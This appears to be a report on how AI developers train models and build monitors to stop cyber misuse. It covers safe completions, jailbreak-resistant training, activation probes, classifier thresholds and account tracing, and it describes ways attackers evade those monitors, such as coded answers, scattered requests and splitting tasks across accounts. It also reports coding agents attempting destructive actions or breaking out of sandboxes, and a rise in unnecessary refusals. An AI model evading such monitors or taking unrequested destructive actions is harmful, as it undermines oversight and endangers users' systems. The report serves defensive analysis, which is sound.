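The policies have also kept changing. OpenAI had already revised its definitions by the time it published the results of that test. In September, it reported a further update for Astra to account for the risks of advanced agents, but it did not publish the new definitions. It did say that the dual-use work it restricts outside trusted access includes vulnerability research at scale and the development of chained exploits, which combine several steps into one attack. In February, OpenAI had listed chained exploitation as a harmful action. The newer policy may not be looser, because the February entry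 concerned attacks on other people's systems, and someone can write an exploit without carrying out an attack.

Anthropic said in July that it might add items to its prohibited category or remove them. More recently, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The drop could come from redrawn categories or more accurate classifiers, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

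With Astra, which requests OpenAI allows also depends on the account. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it has the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests, including most of the dual-use work that its standard policy allows. A maintainer and a suspected intruder could therefore get different answers to the same question, even if neither has applied for trusted access.

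## How is a model trained to help with security work and refuse attacks?

A developer has the model answer many security requests, grades the answers against its own policy and reinforces the good ones. This safety training changes the model itself, so it has an effect even where no monitor is running. But because the model learns from examples, it can misjudge a request unlike any in its training.

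### From a written policy to trained behaviour

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. It starts with a written policy for each kind of risk, which defines what a safe answer may contain. The developer then collects training requests from real conversations, which show how people phrase things, and adds synthetic ones to cover rare situations.

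The first stage of training uses example answers. OpenAI gives a model a request, the policy and an instruction to consult the policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model judges the answers and discards the unsafe ones. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the requests, so it has to learn to apply the policy from memory.

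The examples teach three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests in full. When the policy restricts the content without banning it, the model gives a safe completion, limited to general guidance. When even partial help would be unsafe, the model refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers more requests, other models grade the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer gets a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, and a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The reward is the product of the two scores:

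r = h × s

Suppose the maintainer of the image library asks for a working exploit, which the policy doesn't allow. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| An explanation of the flaw and a patch | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The same, plus a little detail about the exploit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

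The exploit earns no reward, however useful it is, and the bare refusal earns very little, so training pushes the model towards explaining and fixing the flaw. The last row shows a weakness in the formula, because an answer that breaks the policy slightly can score higher than one that follows it completely. Yuan and colleagues say they want to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but how strict the model becomes depends on how heavily the safety grader penalises small violations.

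Finally, the developer tests the model on requests left out of the training data, because a high score on the training requests might only mean that the model had memorised the right answers.

### What safe completion replaced

OpenAI had trained earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent a request seemed to show. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with this approach by giving o3, one of those models, two versions of a question about igniting a firework material from a distance. Both versions asked for the same information, but o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. When they gave GPT-5 the engineering version, it withheld the specifications and suggested consulting safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

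With safe completion, the main test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier, however the user words the request. Stated intent can only make the model's response more restrictive. If a user announces a plan to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and they also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Another model graded the answers to about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive topics. In the first comparison, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and had little overall effect on the safety of answers to other prompts. In the second, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 Thinking was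 also newer and more capable, so its safety training may explain only part of that gain.

Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The gain in helpfulness was clearer. Reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

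The automated grades probably overstate that benefit for malicious prompts. Helpfulness scores for those prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but a bare refusal automatically got the lowest score, and an answer could earn a second point just by adding safety advice.

These results provide little evidence about hacking in particular, because Yuan and colleagues grouped cybersecurity with other illegal activity. Within that group, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts, though they suggest that the extra failures were probably less severe. Their detailed case study covered biology, where 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

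Safe completion may also protect less well in cybersecurity than in biology. A general answer about a virus leaves out laboratory work that is hard to learn. But a skilled attacker can learn exactly where to look from an explanation of a software flaw and a patch for it, then try to build the exploit with other tools.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to improve on bare refusals by making them more explanatory and constructive. It is more conservative than safe completion because it keeps the model's existing boundary between helping and refusing.

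### The trade-off in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI applied this approach to a coding agent with GPT-5.3-Codex, but its system card gives two conflicting accounts of the result. In the summary of the safeguards, OpenAI writes that it trained the model to complete dual-use requests, and to refuse or safely complete only requests for unauthorised destruction on other people's systems. In the section on training, it writes that high-risk dual-use requests get only safe completions, in line with its categories. The maintainer would get her exploit only under the first account. The second account is more specific and probably accurate.

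OpenAI tested the model on held-out chats and agent runs, some with many turns. It combined real requests with synthetic ones and favoured difficult cases, such as requests that its classifiers had flagged. It also included attack and defence scenarios based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques real attackers use.

GPT-5.3-Codex followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex did, but slightly less often than the general-purpose GPT-5.2-Thinking. In return, it gave more help with legitimate security work, which users of a coding tool often need. It was also the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so its mistakes could matter more than those of GPT-5.2-Thinking. The trade is therefore reasonable only if monitoring and account enforcement catch some of the harmful requests the model fails to refuse.

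A month later, OpenAI used the same kind of training for GPT-5.4 Thinking and added new methods to discourage unnecessary refusals and excessive warnings. On difficult cyber requests from real users, the model scored 0.978 for avoiding unsafe answers, up from 0.966 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On synthetic requests, its score fell from 0.993 to 0.987. Neither score measures whether the model refused fewer harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect 1.

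OpenAI's biology tests measured both kinds of error in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 0.998 for safety on the most severe requests, up from Sol's 0.943. Its score for not refusing harmless requests was 0.978, down from 0.989, meaning unnecessary refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Both refusal rates are low, but a coding agent handles far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so even a small increase affects many people.

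### Why agents need their own training

Unlike a chatbot, an agent has to avoid carrying out attacks as well as describing them. It might scan someone's server before writing a refusal, or break into a system because that seemed the quickest way to finish a task. A grader that reads only the final message would miss both failures, so OpenAI also tests whether the agent's actions are safe.

Harm may also become visible only after many steps. An intruder could ask an agent to list the programs on a server, check which are out of date, test whether a login works and then copy some files. The first steps look like routine maintenance, and the agent might discover only at the last one that the files are another company's customer records. The agent has to keep reassessing the task as it learns more, and sometimes stop partway through.

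If an intruder spreads an attack over several sessions, the model may never see enough of the steps together to recognise it. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex and calls it "under-studied". Better training can't fully solve the problem, because each request may be low-risk by itself.

To train an agent's actions, a developer needs an environment, which is a practice workspace with files, tools and a task. For example, OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user had edited files during the task. To prevent accidental data loss, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits while GPT-5.3-Codex worked, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

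That reward was easy to calculate because the user's edits had either survived or not. Misuse is harder to grade because the same command can be legitimate on one server and criminal on another. A useful cyber environment has to include clues about who owns the target and what the user is allowed to do there, and some of those clues should be as ambiguous as they are in real work.

OpenAI's early cyber environments were entirely synthetic. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added semi-synthetic ones to teach its models to act safely as well as answer safely. It builds the test versions from records of real security-related sessions and says they are much more realistic than the earlier environments. Realism matters because a model trained on obvious, artificial attacks might learn to recognise only those. But records of past sessions may contain few examples of a new kind of attack, so OpenAI still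 needs synthetic cases.

OpenAI scores each test run from 0 (clearly forbidden) to 1 (safe and allowed) and reports averages across several sources of chats and agent runs. These averages track ordinary behaviour well but can hide rare, serious failures. For example, a model that carries out one attack in every hundred runs could still average 0.99.

### Training against automated attackers

OpenAI also uses adversarial training, because ordinary examples don't prepare a model for users who try to get past its training. An attacker model writes jailbreaks, and OpenAI trains the main model to resist them. The attacker model can produce far more jailbreaks than human testers could, and it can adapt when the main model improves.

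The main model might learn to resist only the attacker it trained against. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra from an attacker not used in training. It also ran longer tests in which unfamiliar attackers could read the model's replies and change their approach. To pass, the model had to withstand every allowed attempt. Astra did better than earlier models in both kinds of test. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

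Adversarial training can also make a model too suspicious. Yuan and colleagues point out that people often disguise jailbreaks as security research or coursework, so a model that learns to distrust those descriptions will also refuse real researchers and students. The training needs to include legitimate requests that closely resemble the jailbreaks and reward the model for answering them.

### A stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts

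OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for higher-risk accounts. Astra has a similar setting for biology, where it scored 0.977 for safe completion with the stricter boundary on. Astra also applies tighter limits on some subjects when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which reduced the quality of everything the user received, including help with ordinary programming. A stricter boundary removes only certain kinds of security help, so it does less damage when OpenAI has misjudged an account.

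The stricter boundary is still only as reliable as OpenAI's judgement about which accounts need it. A penetration tester whose account resembles an intruder's could lose help that her job requires. A careful intruder with a new account could stay under the standard boundary, at least until OpenAI had seen enough to reclassify the account. Trusted access instead gives vetted professionals models that refuse less.

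### Removing attack material from the training data

All of this training controls when the model uses its hacking skill but doesn't remove the skill. A developer can also try to stop the model from acquiring the skill. Doing so matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without monitoring.

Moonshot tried this method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Safety training had done little to restrain the previous model, Kimi K3. When British and American government institutes tested K3, it helped with exploits and attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

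While developing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily. The company traced this to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

The company then measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

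| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the success rate would have risen by about 57 percentage points from one model to the next. The removal prevented less than 10 of those points, about a sixth of the rise. The effect is larger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model couldn't solve doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But this will hardly stop an attacker who can choose among many flaws, since the model still exploits four out of five.

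The two versions of K3.1 Pro differed mainly in this respect, so the comparison suggests that a model can learn most of the skill of writing exploits from general coding work. Maier reaches a similar conclusion. Maier's further claim that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose goes a little too far, because the original reinforcement learning included security tasks.

The small effect has other possible explanations. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. Removing that knowledge would require either unlearning, which means trying to erase something from a trained model, or training a new model on filtered data from the start. The filter may also have missed some material, because ordinary bug reports and patches contain a lot of information about security. Finally, the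 unfiltered version solved so many tasks that it had little room to score higher, so a harder test might show a wider gap.

On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, only about 5 points more than K3, while its success at exploits more than doubled even after the removal. If general coding skill drives exploit skill, the two don't rise in proportion. One possible reason is that an exploit usually fails completely if any step fails, so a modest gain in reliability can turn many near misses into successes.

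Anthropic's experience suggests that developers can separate the two skills somewhat further. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 no cyber-focused training, and Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 at building exploits by much more than the released K3.1 Pro trailed its unfiltered version. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, so the missing training may not account for all of that gap. Neither case suggests that removing attack material will produce a model that is excellent at programming but has no knowledge of attacks.

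Removal also affects every user equally. A developer can lift a refusal for a maintainer who has verified her identity, but it can't give her access to a skill the model never learned. She could retrain an open-weight model on security material, but so could an intruder. K3.1 Pro still seems to code well after the removal. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind another company's model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 66.4%. Measuring how much the removal reduced K3.1 Pro's coding ability, if at all, would require a coding score for the unfiltered version.

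## How do automated monitors detect misuse during a session?

Developers build a monitor's classifiers separately from the model, so a user who gets past the model's safety training still has to get past the monitor. Developers can also retrain a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did at least twice for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI adapted a design it had already used against biological misuse. A fast topic classifier decides whether content is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower language model, called a reasoning monitor, decides which of OpenAI's risk categories it belongs to. The system checks the user's prompts and the agent's tool calls and output.

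Suppose a user asks the agent to change the colour of a button. The topic classifier allows the request without sending it to the reasoning monitor. Another user, who maintains an image library, asks for a patch for a published flaw in it. The classifier sends this request to the reasoning monitor, which labels it low-risk, and the maintainer gets the patch. When the maintainer asks for a working exploit, the reasoning monitor labels the request high-risk dual use, and the system intervenes.

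The topic classifier runs first because most of a coding agent's work has nothing to do with attacks, and running a reasoning model over all of it would be slow and expensive. A false alarm from the classifier only triggers a second check, but the reasoning monitor can't catch what the classifier misses, because it only checks what the classifier flags. OpenAI therefore sets the classifier to favour recall.

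*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces screening in stages to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, in which a layer that needed little computation quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that Anthropic built to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second on the same traffic, and it passed on about 10% of what it read. Refusing 10% of all requests would make a product impractical, but checking them again is affordable. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it read ten times as much.

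### What the test scores show

OpenAI tested the topic classifier on content that resembled ordinary traffic and set its threshold to catch at least 90% of the cybersecurity content. This figure covers both harmless and harmful content, so the classifier could catch a different share of harmful requests. An openly criminal request should be easy to recognise as cybersecurity, but an attacker may disguise a harmful request as something else.

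The reasoning monitor faced a much harder test, which combined borderline requests with jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

| Content checked by the reasoning monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

When checking responses, the monitor missed about one in nine harmful cases, and about three in four of its flags were wrong. In ordinary use, it would probably catch a larger share of harmful cases from attackers who make no effort to hide, since the test included jailbreaks chosen because they had worked. The share of flags that are correct could be higher or lower, because most harmless requests are easier to clear than borderline ones, but harmful requests are also much rarer than in a test set.

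OpenAI doesn't report what share of the test cases were harmful. The monitor wrongly flagged about three responses for each one it flagged correctly, so at most about a quarter of the test responses can have been harmful. If a tenth were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless ones. OpenAI must have expected a far lower error rate in practice, because it told Codex users that the safeguards would affect only "a very small portion of traffic".

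### Why most flags can be wrong

When harmful requests are rare, most flags are wrong even if the error rate is low. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. The topic classifier catches 90% of them, or 90, and the reasoning monitor catches 88.8% of those 90, or about 80. Suppose also that the two stages together wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges, or about 1,000. Then about 80 of the 1,080 flags, or 7%, are correct.

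The general formula is:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *r* is the recall of the whole system, *b* is the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), and *f* is the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless exchanges that the system flags. With the same invented traffic, changing only the false positive rate gives these results:

| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
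|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |

Better recall would help much less. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges at a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise precision only to 9%.

OpenAI lists false positives among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex. They add to the volume of automated and human review, which can delay the discovery of a real attacker. Because any flag may be a false positive, a single flag is weak evidence against a user, and developers also look at how flags build up on an account.

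The estimate of 80 assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, so the reasoning monitor catches the same share of the 90 exchanges it receives as it would of all 100. This assumption makes only a modest difference here. The system would catch about 89 if the reasoning monitor would have missed the other ten anyway, and about 79 if the two stages never missed the same exchange.

Whether a monitor's misses are independent matters much more over a whole session. If the monitor has a 20% chance of missing each harmful exchange, and the misses are independent, an intruder who needs five such exchanges has about a 0.03% chance of going undetected in all of them. But a disguise that works once will probably work again, so the real chance could be far higher.

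### Monitoring the model's internal activity

The classifiers described so far read text, but with GPT-5.6 OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it produces each piece of text. A classifier can learn to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany harmful content.

When a classifier flags a pattern in the model's activations, the system described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the text resumes. OpenAI uses this safeguard for higher-risk situations on Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. It has to train the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

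OpenAI also built a topic classifier that reads activations, and runs it alongside the one that reads text. If either flags something, the reasoning monitor examines it. Using both classifiers makes sense because the reasoning monitor never examines what the first stage misses, although more harmless content will also reach it. OpenAI kept the same design for GPT-6 Astra.

The monitor for these models is stricter than their safety training. For users without trusted access, it blocks some high-risk dual-use help that the model might otherwise give. The monitor still runs for vetted users, but on a more permissive setting.

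OpenAI measured the recall of GPT-5.6's whole two-stage system on another set of difficult cases:

| Subject | Prompts | Responses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |

The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or responses alone, so OpenAI probably counts a case as caught if the monitor flags either one. Overall recall for cybersecurity would then be about 95% if misses on prompts and responses were independent. The actual figure is barely higher than for responses alone, which suggests that when the monitor misses a harmful prompt, it usually misses the response as well.

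These figures don't show whether reading activations helped. OpenAI gives no comparable result for the system without the new classifiers, and the 88.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex came from a different test of the reasoning monitor alone. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Some of the additional activity blocked may be harmless, since the company acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder benign users.

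### What research on probes has found

Published research gives a clearer picture of how well such classifiers work. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one point in the text, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. (This *b* is not the base rate.) A probe takes almost no extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations.

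Each example used to train a probe has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, and the opening of a harmful answer may be innocent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the training towards the most revealing parts of each answer. They also averaged the probe's score over a run of consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), so that one odd score could not flag an entire answer.

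The final system screens all traffic with a probe, then uses a probe and a separate classifier model together to examine whatever the first probe flags. It used about one-fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that read every exchange. In a trial, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system.

The probe and the text classifier also worked better together than either did alone, because they picked up different signals. The prompt and response checks on GPT-5.6 seem to lack this independence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues which found that probes were a stronger defence than language models against requests hidden in ciphers. One possible reason is that the monitored model has to work out what a coded request means before it can answer, so the meaning may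 show up in its activations even when the text looks like nonsense.

But Anthropic's test concerned weapons, so its flag rate probably won't carry over to coding agents. Few ordinary conversations come close to explaining how to make a chemical weapon, whereas programmers regularly deal with security flaws. Even a rate of 0.05% would produce 500 flags in the hypothetical traffic above. If these included all 100 harmful exchanges, 80% of the flags would still be wrong.

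### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The weapons system is one of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The constitution is a written set of rules for what content the classifier should restrict and allow. Anthropic uses these rules to create synthetic training conversations, so it can change what the classifier does by rewriting the rules and retraining it.

Earlier constitutional classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers exploited this by scattering a request across a longer text, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the prompt. Anthropic's newer "exchange classifier" continually checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes.

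Anthropic compared the two designs by paying people to attack them. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. That is about half as many per query, but two weaknesses are too few to give a precise rate. The newer design cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic later added a cheap first stage and then probes.

Reading the whole exchange should be especially useful with coding agents, because their output is often hard to interpret by itself. A short script that logs in to a server and copies a folder could be a backup or a theft, and the earlier messages may show which.

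### The safety margin

A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system intervenes. Anthropic sets this threshold low to create a safety margin, which consists of blocked requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic classes many of the requests in the margin as low-risk dual use.

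Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and almost all the harmful ones score above 0.6. Anthropic might set the blocking threshold at 0.2, even though 0.6 would seem sufficient. The system would then block a maintainer's request to check her library for common mistakes if it scored 0.3.

The margin gives some protection against weak jailbreaks and against cases where the classifier underestimates a harmful request. If the threshold is 0.2, a disguise that lowers every score by 0.2 lets through requests that would otherwise have scored up to 0.4, and nearly all of those are harmless. If the threshold is 0.6, the same disguise lets through requests that would otherwise have scored up to 0.8, including many harmful ones. But no practical margin would stop a disguise that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.1.

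At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags and covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as cybersecurity, so it is not a false positive rate for cybersecurity. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from the weapons research, because a session can contain many exchanges.

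Anthropic also tested Fable 5's hacking skill with the classifiers set to block, and the model made no progress. The tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards, so the results show only that the classifiers stop attackers who ask openly.

A developer can shrink the margin by raising the threshold, but that lets more harmful requests through. It can instead make the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic did this for biology, where Fable 5 had launched with almost all queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

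Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the company published no recall figures from before and after the change. Improvements on that scale may also be harder to achieve in cybersecurity, because a maintainer and an intruder can make identical requests to find a bug, whereas a question about someone's own lab results is easy to distinguish from weapons research.

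### Block, notify or fall back

When a classifier flags a request, the simplest response is to block it, but this also denies legitimate users an answer when the classifier is wrong. The system can instead fall back to a weaker model, which limits an attacker to what that model can and will provide. A legitimate user flagged by mistake then gets a worse answer, but it may still be useful, which makes low precision easier to tolerate.

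The two companies have used these responses differently:

| Model | What happens to a flagged cyber request |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, at launch | GPT-5.2 answers some high-risk requests instead |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The system blocks the answer, and users of ChatGPT and Codex can retry with a less capable model |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 answers instead |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers instead |

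The Claude entries are Anthropic's current settings for its apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the fallback model depends on the subject of the request. Biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, but requests for offensive cyber techniques still go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 would be a poor fallback for those requests because they also trigger a switch to another model there. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, requests that may trigger a switch include exploit generation, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities.

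Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may also block the request. Some requests to Fable never reach a second model. For example, Anthropic directly blocks attempts to extract Fable's private reasoning.

The cause of a flag may be hard to find in an agent's session because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback to a weaker model. The weaker model stays in place for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and switching back may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

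Developers who build on Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up fallback themselves. If they don't, their software receives a refusal. Anthropic's developer guide shows that the refusal can include a category, such as "cyber", so that the software can respond appropriately.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber classifiers produce false positives at a higher rate than some of its others. The company charges for certain requests that it blocks before any output, but only in the categories where its classifiers have the lowest false positive rates. As of September 2026, these categories included biology but not cybersecurity.

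OpenAI added a different kind of monitor for Astra, which looks for actions the user didn't ask for, such as deleting data or sending it elsewhere. It reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so OpenAI warns that a harmful action may happen before it intervenes.

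Developers also have to decide whether to tell users when a monitor flags their requests. A notice lets an honest user rephrase the request or apply for trusted access, but an attacker can use it to learn which attempts failed. When OpenAI began rerouting requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice, and the company promised to add one to its other products within days.

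Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's safeguards outside cybersecurity and biology from users, but stopped doing so within days of the launch. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

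## How is misuse traced across sessions and accounts?

Developers trace misuse by recording what each account does, adding up the monitor's flags over time and investigating the accounts that look most dangerous. A monitor that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack whose individual steps look harmless. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra therefore covers users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

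### Splitting up a task

Suppose an intruder wants to break into a company's server through a flaw in its image library. The intruder uses one account to ask why a certain file crashes the library, a second to ask which version the company's website seems to use, and a third to tidy a script that uploads files. Programmers ask such things every day, so a classifier that blocked them would block too much ordinary work to be useful. The requests look suspicious only to someone who knows they come from the same person.

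If the intruder uses a single account, weak evidence can add up. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to an intruder, and that a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from an intruder's account as from an ordinary one. If each request counts as separate evidence, the odds that the account belongs to an intruder after *n* such requests are:

odds = (1 / 9,999) × 3ⁿ

One request raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.03%, and eight raise it to about 40%. If the intruder spreads the eight requests over eight accounts, the probability for each account rises only to 0.03%.

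These invented figures exaggerate how fast suspicion should grow, because real requests are not independent evidence. Anyone working on one security problem will ask many related questions, so a penetration tester would reach the same score as the intruder.

### From a flag to a ban

When OpenAI's monitor flags a Codex session, automated systems analyse the account's activity more deeply, and people review some of the high-risk cases. OpenAI considers the harm the activity could do and what the user seems to intend, and records strikes against the account. It may act against dual-use work if it sees malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits.

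In February 2026, OpenAI could warn, restrict or ban an account. By September, it could also monitor an account more closely or move it to stricter blocking settings.

OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for high-risk accounts, as part of a wider effort to make its safeguards work across conversations. A monitor could then assess the request to tidy an upload script together with the earlier question about the company's website. But an intruder who opens a new account for each step may never look risky enough for the monitors to get this extra context.

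Human review is also slow and expensive. If reviewers had to clear 1,000 harmless sessions a day at ten minutes each, the work would occupy about 20 people full-time. Automated analysis can reduce the number of sessions they have to review, but it may also discard a session involving real misuse.

### One customer with many users

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product. A firm that sells a coding assistant to 10,000 programmers may send all their requests through one account, so OpenAI would see them as a single customer's history. If one of those programmers used the assistant to attack a hospital, banning the account would also cut off the other 9,999.

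The safety identifier is meant to prevent this. It is an optional field in which the firm can label the end user behind each request, so that OpenAI can connect that person's requests and restrict only that person. It helps only if the firm gives each user a stable label. If anyone can sign up to the coding assistant for free, a banned user may come back with a new label the same day.

OpenAI describes a related gap in its separate monitor for actions that users didn't request. Some API requests have no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks them, but it can't link them into one record or automatically pause the conversation.

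### What dangerous accounts have in common

Reviewers can't examine every account closely, so it would help to know which signs of danger are reliable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of the users behind them had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

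The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. They added these components instead of multiplying them, so a user who built working malware would get a substantial score even if Anthropic knew of no victim. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

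Two of the usual warning signs, a user's technical skill and the number of attack techniques an account used, were only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. Their correlations with it were 0.28 and 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The strongest sign was lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The 54 users who had Claude help with this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

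The only user with the maximum risk score, a state-linked espionage group, used 30 techniques, though several low-risk users used more. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude Code that let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this kind of orchestration, which counting suspicious requests would miss.

These findings are partly circular because the model's contribution is part of the score, and a model working inside a victim's network contributes a lot. The study also includes only users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and users who escaped detection may behave differently.

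### Two campaigns from 2025

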